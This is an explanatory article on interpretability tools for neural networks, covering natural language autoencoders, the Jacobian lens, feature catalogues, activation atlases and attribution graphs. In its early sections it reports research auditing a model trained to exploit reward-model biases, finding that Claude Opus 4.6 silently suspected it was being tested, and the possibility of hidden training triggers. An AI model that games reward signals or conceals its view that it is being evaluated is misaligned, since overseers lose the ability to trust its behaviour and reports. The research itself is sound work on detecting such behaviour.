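They also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually rhymes with "rabbit". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse and cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that point. When the added change was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and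 "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have encouraged the model to say it. In a second experiment, Opus 4.6 was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. This edit didn't mention the answer, so the result is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

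### Expressive but unreliable

Free text can express connections that no single feature in a dictionary represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea that connected them. The NLA's explanations described such habits as known reward-model biases, and agents that used the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data.

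The NLA had an advantage in this test because it started as a copy of the altered model and so shared some of its knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and checked whether any explanation mentioned being in an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had at least one such explanation, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 responses had one, and both came from conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but the share of such responses fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as it should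 if it tracks suspicion.

The biggest weakness of NLAs is confabulation. On a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Such false claims are common and did not become rarer with more training. Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true than isolated ones. Readers can't check claims about what the model is thinking against the passage, but the errors they find in the claims they can check are a good reason to doubt the rest.

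A researcher can test the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature separately, but an NLA doesn't show which part of the activation led to which sentence. An NLA is also slow because it generates about 500 tokens of text per activation. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

An NLA explains one moment in one text, whereas a label describes what a unit does across many texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried to label sparse autoencoder features with an NLA by giving its verbalizer a feature's direction instead of an activation. This produced passable explanations for some features, though they call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. They also tried the reverse, using the reconstructor to turn an existing label into a vector and comparing it with the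 feature, but the scores were almost always very bad. They suspect a mistake in their approach, so the low scores are weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

An NLA makes it possible to measure how much detail words lose, which was the objection raised in 2018. A score of 0.7, for example, means that 30% of the variance is lost in the conversion to text and back. Several paragraphs can also preserve distinctions that a two-word label can't. But the score measures how much another network recovers from the text, not how much a person understands. The researchers also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For instance, a model might respond to a hidden trigger planted in training without being able to describe it.

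### The Jacobian Lens

The Jacobian Lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of single tokens instead of paragraphs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. It uses a Jacobian, which is a table of gradients. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in an earlier layer changes. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

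J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. A gradient from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the way it happens to use the concept in that prompt. Averaging isolates the general tendency. To read an activation h, software then calculates:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

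W_U is the matrix the model uses to convert its final residual stream into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once the average is available, each reading requires little computation and no second language model.

The result resembles the list of promoted tokens on a dashboard, but that list counts only a feature's direct effect on the output. The J-lens also includes the average effect through later layers, so it can produce readable words earlier in the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are still mostly noise.

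Neuronpedia offers a public version of the lens, with a simple example. A Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. "Spiders" is at the top of the lens's list, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

To test whether such words affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model's answer changed to rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

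The researchers then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into two parts, one that could be built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, succeeded in 5%. The part of the representation that corresponds to words is small, but it largely determines what the model reports.

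These results partly support using words as symbols. Olah and colleagues argued that the best symbols for a network come from its own medium, and at least some of a language model's internal representations seem to be organized around words. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the lens can find only directions associated with tokens and would have missed equally important nonverbal ones. Lens directions also account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Few sparse autoencoder features align with them, and most of the others relate to low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

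Even within its range, the lens gives an incomplete description. "Prompt injection", the name for instructions hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two tokens. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, though a sentence or an attribution graph could. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

A model can use information even when the word for it is missing from the top of the lens's list. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared near the top of the list. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear there. The model had used the grammatical category both times.

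The researchers could at least look for this category by name. The intervention tests of both tools also used concepts that people could name in advance, such as a rabbit, a reward or a sport, so they can't show what either tool would display for the alien abstractions that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

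## Catalogues and maps of all the features in a model

Pictures, excerpts and labels explain one unit at a time. Someone who wants an overview of a whole layer, or who doesn't yet know which unit to look at, needs a display of all the units together. Designers have built catalogues, which give every unit its own page, and maps, which place similar items near each other on a plane. Both existed for image classifiers by 2020.

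### A page for every neuron

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* was an early catalogue. It showed synthesized images for all the units in GoogLeNet's layers 3a to 5b. Readers could click on a layer to see its units side by side.

OpenAI's *Microscope*, released in April 2020, extended the idea to eight or nine other image networks (the announcement gives both numbers). They included AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2, and the collection contained millions of images, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. Microscope showed each network as a diagram of connected layers, each with hundreds of units (InfoQ, 2020). Visitors could see synthesized images, the dataset images that strongly activated a unit, and plots of the unit's responses to families of artificial images.

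The catalogue was meant to make claims about neurons easy to check. A researcher might claim that unit 447 in GoogLeNet's layer 4c detects cars, and that it combines a wheel detector (unit 373 in layer 4b) with a window detector (unit 237). Because every neuron had its own link, a reader could open all three pages in seconds instead of spending minutes generating the pictures. The links also identified which version of GoogLeNet the claim was about, since several were in use. The catalogue also helped researchers without much computing power, because generating pictures for whole networks can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

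OpenAI credits this speed with the discovery of unexpected units such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely patterned area meets a smooth one. Researchers found these detectors by browsing and would probably never have searched for them by name.

### From browsing to searching

Bricken and colleagues published a similar catalogue for language-model features in 2023, covering 90 dictionaries. Each feature has an address, such as A/1/2357 for feature 2357 in dictionary A/1. Templeton and colleagues kept this system a year later, and their Golden Gate Bridge feature is 34M/31164353. Readers of either paper can click on an address and inspect the evidence for that feature, as they could with the links in Microscope.

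Browsing works for a few hundred channels in an image classifier but not for millions of features in a language model. Templeton and colleagues describe exploring that many features as an important open problem.

Neuronpedia relies mainly on search. Its home page offers more than 50 million searchable features and other vectors, which may be an undercount given the size of its Gemma 3 collection alone. There are two ways to search:

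- By explanation: the user types a concept, and the site finds features whose labels are close to it in meaning.
- By inference: the user enters a text, and the site runs a model on it and lists the features that respond most.

Searching for features by their labels works only if the labels are good. Neuronpedia has two automatic labels for feature 11173 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. One describes words related to "ica" or "apestica", and the other describes terms with the suffix "ica" from science, geography and culture. Someone searching for features about word endings would be more likely to find this one through the second label. If a feature's only label is wrong, the search may miss it.

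Searching by inference doesn't depend on labels, but the user has to think of a suitable text. It also returns features that respond to that text whether or not they affect what the model does next. Neither searching by inference nor searching labels helps much in finding a feature that nobody knows to look for, such as the equivalent of a high-low frequency detector. The nearest thing to browsing is a button that opens a random feature.

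Neuronpedia took the idea of linkable units further than Microscope. Every dashboard has a permanent address, and users can collect dashboards in lists or embed them in other web pages. Since March 2024, programs have also been able to retrieve the data through an API. The platform became open source in March 2025, with 4 terabytes of datasets, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Other researchers can therefore build their own displays using the catalogue.

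Because analysing every feature is impractical, another approach is to guide users to those of particular interest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a visual tool designed to do this for language models that sort texts into categories.

A smaller catalogue is also easier to check. Liu and Han tested labels by hand for a random sample of 150 directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). Annotators looked at a direction's top examples, proposed a label, and wrote sentences that should activate the direction, along with matched sentences that should not. If the results were weak, they revised the label. It would be hard to check millions of features this carefully.

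### What the catalogues contain

Microscope could include every channel in a layer because the channels are parts of the network, but a catalogue of learned features contains only the features in a particular dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had their own features, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active features.

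A model can have a concept that has no feature of its own in the catalogue, and the dictionary may still represent that concept through a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone who searched the catalogue for "New York City" would not find it and might wrongly conclude that it isn't represented.

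The features in a catalogue depend partly on the training run of the sparse autoencoder that produced it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs the features of two dictionaries so that the average similarity between partners is as high as possible. It counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of the same partner. The similarities form two distinct groups. Some features have a close counterpart in the other dictionary, while others are "orphans", whose partners are relatively unrelated.

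Bricken and colleagues had made a harder comparison, between dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer transformers. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' neurons. Learned features are therefore not arbitrary, but a label such as 34M/31164353 identifies an entry in one dictionary, whereas unit 447 in layer 4c is part of GoogLeNet itself. If researchers retrain the dictionary, some old entries may have no counterpart in the new one.

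### How the Activation Atlas works

Even a complete catalogue shows units separately, although a network nearly always uses many at once. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader much less about English than the words they form. Their atlas of GoogLeNet is a map of the combinations that occur in practice. To make one for a layer, they take five steps:

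1. Run a million random photographs from ImageNet, GoogLeNet's training dataset, through the network. For each photograph, record the activations at one random position, away from the edges. Each record is a vector, or list, of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the million vectors on a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
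4. Synthesize an image for each average.
5. Label each cell with the category that its activations support most.

Step 4 resembles the method for a single channel, but the target is a direction that involves many channels. If v is the average vector and h is the vector that the synthesized image produces, the search tries to maximize:

score = (h·v) × (cosine similarity of h and v)ⁿ

The first factor rewards strong activation along v. The second favours images whose activations point in the same direction as v, so it penalises images that also excite channels outside the combination. A larger n gives the direction more weight.

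Step 5 uses the estimate from the 2018 interfaces, activation times gradient, summed over all channels. Averaging this estimate over a cell shows which categories the cell's activations tend to support across photographs. In early layers, these averages are small and the labels fairly arbitrary, because a texture without context is weak evidence for any category. The researchers can also scale each cell's picture by the number of activations in the cell to show how common the combination is.

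### From the atlas to a baseball

In the atlas of layer mixed4c, animal heads are at the top left. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and water. The other side has regions for printed text and for people, although very few of GoogLeNet's categories are about people. Atlases of several layers also show how concepts combine. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support the category "sandbar", but they appear together in a single cell in a later layer.

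Filtering the atlas by category shows which features the network uses to recognize that category. In layer mixed4d, "fireboat" depends on windows, cranes and water. Windows are stronger evidence for "streetcar" than for "fireboat", so the network has to use other features, such as water, to tell the two apart.

Carter and colleagues also compared pairs of categories by arranging activations according to how much more they supported one than the other. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to the stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and GoogLeNet's top category changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top category was "baseball".

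They found something similar with "scuba diver" and "snorkel". A shiny round object on the scuba side mostly supported "steam locomotive", and the network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. The researchers used the term "multi-use" features for detectors that respond to very different concepts that look alike. Cammarata later explained the cat and car neuron in a similar way.

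To check that these weren't isolated successes, the researchers tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs per category. The patches changed the classification to the intended category in about two out of five photographs, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared the patches with squares of random noise to check that the patches weren't working just by covering up the animal.

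Patches optimized by software are far more effective, but people made these by looking at a display and predicting how the network would go wrong. Few explanation interfaces have evidence this good. It doesn't show how often people read an atlas correctly, because the researchers chose the examples, tested one network, and say that many pictures in the atlas would make poor patches.

### What the atlas leaves out

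An atlas shows only the activations in its sample. A million photographs is more than enough for GoogLeNet, and 100,000 often worked too, but an atlas made from another dataset might look quite different. The atlas also depends on the UMAP settings and the grid size, since averaging over large cells can hide important details. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the activations with standard clustering methods instead, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

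Readers also have to be careful when interpreting the space between cells. In the fruit region, for example, one path runs from a few large fruits to many small ones. The researchers drew such paths on the finished map and don't know whether the paths are equally smooth in the original activation space.

Atlases of two layers in one network, or of two slightly different networks, are hard to compare because similar content appears in unrelated places. An atlas also doesn't show which channels contributed to a cell's picture, of a beach for example, or how those channels might combine with others.

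### Maps of feature directions

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues also used UMAP, but on the directions in their dictionaries rather than on activations. Their interactive map has 4,608 points, one for each feature in two dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features. Another version adds a dictionary of 16,384, so readers can see features split as dictionaries grow. Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, has one feature in the smallest dictionary, three in the next and many more in the largest, and these features cluster together on the map.

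Comparing neighbours like these can reveal unexpected distinctions. Of the three base64 features, one responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third responds to strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first.

Templeton and colleagues also published a UMAP, but concentrated on neighbourhoods, which show one feature and those closest to it by cosine similarity. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The neighbourhoods combine all three dictionaries, so they show how one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Like search, this display requires the user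 to pick a starting point.

The language-model maps plot each feature's direction once, whereas the atlas plots activation vectors, each of which a dictionary would describe as a sum of several features.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the directions were (0.87, 0.5) for citations, (−0.87, 0.5) for HTTP requests and (0, −1) for Korean. A map of directions has only these three points, whatever the model reads. An atlas has a point for every text in the sample. A text with only a citation appears at (0.87, 0.5), but one with a citation and an HTTP request appears at (0, 1), where the map of directions has no point.

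The atlas therefore shows which combinations occur and how often. A map of directions shows which directions are available, but not which ones the model uses together. It also gives every feature the same space, however rarely the model uses it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which about 2.5% of a dictionary's features account for nearly all the activation, so almost every point on a map of its directions would represent a feature that contributes almost nothing.

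Each point on a map of directions leads to a dashboard about one feature, which is easier to interpret than an average of many activations. A language-model atlas would also need something to display in each cell. It could show the excerpts whose activations are closest to the cell's average, but reading them would take much longer than looking at a picture.

### Newer maps for text models

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that maps with a single level, such as Neuronpedia's, are too cluttered for finding features. Their tool, Concept Explorer, has several levels and arranges features by their labels instead of their directions. They demonstrated it on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model:

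1. A language model wrote a short label for each feature, based on the 16 excerpts that activated it most.
2. Another model converted each label into an embedding that represents its meaning.
3. The layout software linked similar labels and took random walks along the links. The features that these walks visited most became landmarks.
4. The top level of the map shows only landmarks. Selecting one opens the features it represents on the level below.

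A landmark for symbols on the map opens into 20 features, including some for programming tokens and others for list separators. Grouping features this way makes a large dictionary easier to browse, and the tool needs only labels and excerpts, not the model itself. But the map places features by how similar their descriptions are, so two unrelated features can end up side by side because their labels are equally vague.

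Errors in the labels can also produce false clusters. The labelling prompt used double angle brackets to mark the token where a feature was active, and several labels describe these brackets as if they were part of the text. A group of "placeholder markers" that Marcílio-Jr and Eler present as a finding may therefore come partly from their own prompt. They also search for rare concepts by looking for labels that are unlike the others, but a feature with an unusual label isn't necessarily rarely active. One of their examples responds to dashes and list markers.

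Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, doubt that displaying every feature at once is useful, since many are of low quality. In their SAE Semantic Explorer, the user loads a list of concepts, such as animals and foods. The tool then uses Neuronpedia's API to find features with similar labels and shows only those. It draws them twice, once with UMAP and once as a graph made by a method called ball mapper:

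1. Choose a radius, and pick enough features as centres for balls of that radius to cover all the features.
2. Draw one node for each ball.
3. Connect two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.

The tool shrinks the radius until no node contains more than five features, unless the user sets another limit. It groups features in the original space, so the grouping doesn't depend on where the nodes appear on the screen. On features from Gemma 2 2B, one node contained sugar, honey and bee, which connected the foods to the animals.

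| Map | What a point or node stands for | What makes two items close |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Atlas (Carter and colleagues) | Activations that occurred, averaged within a cell | Similar activations |
| Feature map (Bricken and colleagues) | One feature | Similar directions |
| Neighbourhood (Templeton and colleagues) | One feature | Similar directions |
| Concept Explorer (Marcílio-Jr and Eler) | One feature | Similar labels |
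| Ball mapper graph (Yan and colleagues) | A small group of features | Features in common |

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses "atlas" to mean a dictionary shared by several models rather than a picture. A single encoder turns the activations of all the reference models into one list of features, and each model has its own decoder. The shared list addresses a problem that Olah and colleagues raised in 2018. Two networks have no common list of units, which made the original atlases hard to compare. A smaller dictionary covers what the shared one does not capture in the model being audited.

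### Does distance on a map mean anything?

A map can mislead if features with similar directions have unrelated meanings, or if the layout puts features together whose directions are not similar.

The published neighbourhoods suggest that features with similar directions usually have similar meanings. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, took a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected 36 close neighbours from three dictionaries. GPT-4o described the texts that activated each feature, and every description concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. The paper cautions that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity in meaning. The check also covered only one neighbourhood and included no distant features for comparison.

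*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) notes that such neighbourhoods were not obvious in advance, because the directions in the toy model of superposition were roughly perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features have similar directions when they have similar effects. For example, several features might respond to full stops in different contexts, but all of them should make a capital letter more likely. If so, two neighbouring features may be more alike in their effects on the model's output than in the texts that activate them.

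The choice between encoder and decoder directions also matters when mapping features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that only the decoder directions are suitable for judging whether features are related. An encoder has to keep its feature inactive most of the time, so its direction tends to be perpendicular to typical activations, whatever the feature means.

Designers can compare features by when they are active instead of by their directions. Bricken and colleagues did this to trace how three features for technical writing split in larger dictionaries. They connected two features if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where at least one was active. Features sometimes merged as well as split, so the result was not a tree, and a map with nested levels would have hidden the merges.

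The layout is a more serious problem, because any flat map of a 512-dimensional space, including one made with UMAP, has to distort some distances. On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, whereas in 512 dimensions, 513 can. Yan and colleagues found two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map. In the middle layers, UMAP also showed two large clusters of concepts where the ball mapper graph showed several smaller ones. Their tool compensates by highlighting a feature's three true nearest neighbours when the user clicks on it.

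In a better test, people would rate how related the two features in each pair are without knowing how far apart they are on the map. The baseball experiment went further, because researchers used the map to predict a mistake and then produced it. The evidence for the language-model maps is mostly that their clusters look sensible to the people who made the maps, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw sensible patterns even along random directions.

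## Attribution: from heatmaps to edges between features

A map places related features near each other, but it doesn't show whether one feature activates another or whether either affects the output. Attribution estimates these effects. In 2018 it was usually displayed as a saliency map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argued that pixels are the wrong unit to explain and that a saliency map covers just one category at a time. These criticisms concern only what the map displays, so the article kept the underlying calculations and applied them to hidden layers.

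### Attribution by position and by channel

One way to apply attribution to a hidden layer is to score each position, which might represent a detected floppy ear rather than a pixel's colour. Class Activation Mapping, an existing family of methods, also scored hidden-layer positions, but it drew the results onto the photograph, so viewers could not see what the layer had detected. Olah and colleagues overlaid the scores on synthesized pictures of each position's activations. They also calculated attribution between hidden layers, so that hovering over a position in one layer highlighted the related positions in the others.

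Attribution can be summed by position or by channel, and each method loses information. Suppose that, at the head of a dog in a photograph, a floppy-ear detector adds 4 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and a curly-fur detector subtracts 3. Attribution by position gives the head a score of 1, which looks like weak evidence even though it combines two strong pieces of evidence that nearly cancel out. Attribution by channel separates the 4 from the −3, but it adds up each detector's effects over the whole photograph, so the viewer needs a separate heatmap to find the ear.

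### Activation times gradient

Both kinds of attribution multiply a neuron's activation a by the gradient of the output y:

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

The attribution of a position or channel is the sum over all its neurons.

Olah and colleagues chose this formula because it was simple. They thought no attribution method was clearly right, and that designers could replace theirs without changing the interfaces. GoogLeNet has steps that pass on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the gradient noisy. For the maps by position, they therefore shared the gradient among the values in each neighbourhood in proportion to their activations. This made the heatmaps smoother, but they no longer showed exactly how the network's output would change.

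The formula has a more basic problem when units interact. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, a = 2 for a floppy ear and b = 3 for a snout, so that y = 6. The gradient is 3 for the ear and 2 for the snout. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives both detectors an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, twice the actual score. Raising the activations from zero one at a time gives the right total but no fixed division. If the ear comes first, the score stays at zero until the snout is added, so the snout gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the ear gets it all. This problem is called path dependence, because the credit depends on the path taken from zero to the actual activations.

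Path dependence does not arise between adjacent layers. Before the ReLU step, a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each activation contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added. Olah and colleagues considered attribution well founded in this case. Over longer distances, they had found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution to pixels, and they did not believe that path dependence dominated the results. They offered this as an impression from experience, without measurements.

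### Making distant features behave like neighbours

Attribution graphs for language models connect features that may be many layers apart, which should make attribution less reliable than between adjacent layers. Ameisen and colleagues address this by rewriting the model's computation on one prompt so that every pair of features interacts like neurons in adjacent layers. They replace the MLPs' neurons with transcoder features and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also fix the attention weights and the divisor in normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream, at their values from the original run. With its attention weights fixed, a head only moves information and transforms it linearly.

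The result is the local replacement model. The only nonlinear operation left in it is the threshold that decides whether each feature is active.

What one feature contributes to another is now easy to calculate. A source feature s writes its decoder directions into the residual stream. Fixed linear routes carry them to the layer and token of the target feature t, which reads the stream along its encoder direction. In symbols:

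w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ from ℓₛ up to ℓₜ − 1 of dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→ℓₜ) enc(t)

edge(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here dec(s, ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, enc(t) is the direction the target reads, and J is a table of gradients from a backward pass with all the nonlinear parts held fixed. The virtual weight w is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the source's activation. An edge is therefore still activation times gradient, as in 2018, but the gradient is now constant, so the estimate no longer depends on a path.

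Adding up all of a feature's incoming edges gives its pre-activation, the value before the threshold:

h(t) = sum over all sources s of edge(s→t)

Suppose that two source features have activations of 2 and 3 and virtual weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to the same target:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sum (pre-activation of the target) | | | 0.4 |

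The target's activation is 0.4 if its threshold is 0.3, but the target stays off if the threshold is 0.5. In a real graph, the sum also includes edges from the prompt's tokens and error nodes.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders would not give such simple edges, because both factors of the attribution would depend on the input.

In the graph for the "DAG" acronym, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features have edges to features for saying its first letter in the right position, which have edges to a "say DAG" feature and to the output. Features for being inside an acronym also support the answer. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

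Nothing in this derivation is specific to text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders and circuit tracing to image generators. On FLUX.1[dev], one of these generators, the transcoders' normalized reconstruction error is 0.04 to 0.23 for the part of the model that processes the image and at most 0.029 for the part that processes the text prompt.

### What is exact and what is local

On the prompt for which the graph was built, every feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its pre-activation, and the replacement model's output matches the original's, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed. This would be true even with a very poor transcoder, but the graph would then consist largely of error nodes and explain little.

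The replacement score, which measures how much influence passes through features, also depends on how many of them are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction came second on this score. It had 452 active features per token, against a budget of 360 for the paper's own design, and the extra features gave the graph more paths.

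Once anything changes, the edges only predict the effect. If feature A's activation rises from 2 to 4, the graph predicts that the target's pre-activation will rise from 0.4 to 1.4. In the real model, the change could also alter what the heads attend to, the normalization and the size of the transcoder's errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Only interventions on the original model can show how quickly the replacement model's predictions diverge from its behavior.

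Attribution graphs are also somewhat narrow, like saliency maps, because they usually trace back from the score of a particular next token. A question such as "why did the model treat this request as harmful?" may not correspond to any one token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the graph the same way but traces back from the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether a concept is present. The graph shows which features made the concept detectable on a given prompt.

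### Weights that hold for every input

An edge in an attribution graph applies to only one prompt, but readers often want to know how two features are connected in general. In the vision circuits studies of 2020 and 2021, researchers could find this in the network's weights, which are the same for every input. For example, they could read the weights connecting GoogLeNet's car detector to the wheel and window detectors below it without choosing a photograph.

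In a transformer, the connection between two features can vary between prompts. For features at the same token, part of the virtual weight comes from a direct route along the residual stream and depends only on the two features' directions. The rest passes through attention heads, so it changes with the attention pattern. Suppose feature A's weight of 0.5 consists of 0.2 from the direct route and 0.3 from a head that attends with a weight of 0.6 and multiplies what it carries by 0.5. On another prompt, where the head attends with a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.05 and the total is 0.25. Features at different tokens have no direct route, so their whole connection depends on attention.

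The direct part is the natural candidate for a global weight:

V(s→t) = (sum of what s writes in the layers before t) · (the direction t reads)

The problem with these weights is interference. Superposition makes directions overlap, so unrelated features get nonzero weights. In the earlier example with two neurons, the directions for citations and HTTP requests were (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5). If one feature writes the citation direction and a later feature reads the HTTP direction, the weight between them is about −0.5. This weight has no effect if no text contains both a citation and an HTTP request, but it still appears in a list of weights. A transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs of features.

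Ameisen and colleagues found this in practice when they listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. To filter them out, the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the two features are together:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

E means the average over many tokens, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is there. These invented numbers for the game feature show the effect:

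| Source feature | Weight V | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ultimate frisbee" | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weakly connected but very active | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature even though that feature has by far the largest weight. In the researchers' real example, the correction kept the connections to "Ultimate frisbee" and to another feature for naming games, and removed many unrelated concepts.

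The last row shows that a tiny weight can produce a high TWERA if the source is active enough, and the researchers found many such cases. When this happens, the list mostly shows which features occur together, which a reader could learn without the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction deletes the connection that explains why. TWERA also covers only the direct route, so it leaves out everything that attention carries.

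Restricting the set of features worked better. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for adding 6 and 9 and for adding 7 and 8. Addition is unusually suitable because researchers can list every problem, which they can't do for prompts that involve flattery or deception.

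### When attention is the explanation

Neither edges nor global weights explain why a model attends to one token rather than another, and on some prompts this selection is the main step in the computation.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, where the model repeats an earlier name, Ameisen and colleagues' graph shows the model copying "Sally" but not how it finds the word to copy. They admit that this is a step backwards, because earlier researchers had already explained such repetition, called induction, in transformers made only of two attention layers. In those models, a head in the first layer marks "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a head in the second layer finds a word with that mark and copies it.

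An attribution graph can miss an important part of how a model chooses its answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options. This is correct, but the list also contained an "A" and a "C", and the graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers found three features that seem to respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They had to find them by hand because the features worked by directing attention, which the graph doesn't trace.

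A designer who reused the 2018 interface unchanged would have the same problem. The interface shows what a unit detects and how much it contributes, and both can be correct on these prompts but still leave out what matters.

### Features that matter because they are off

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. It can name Michael Jordan's sport partly because these features are off. To explain why a model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out what switched these features off.

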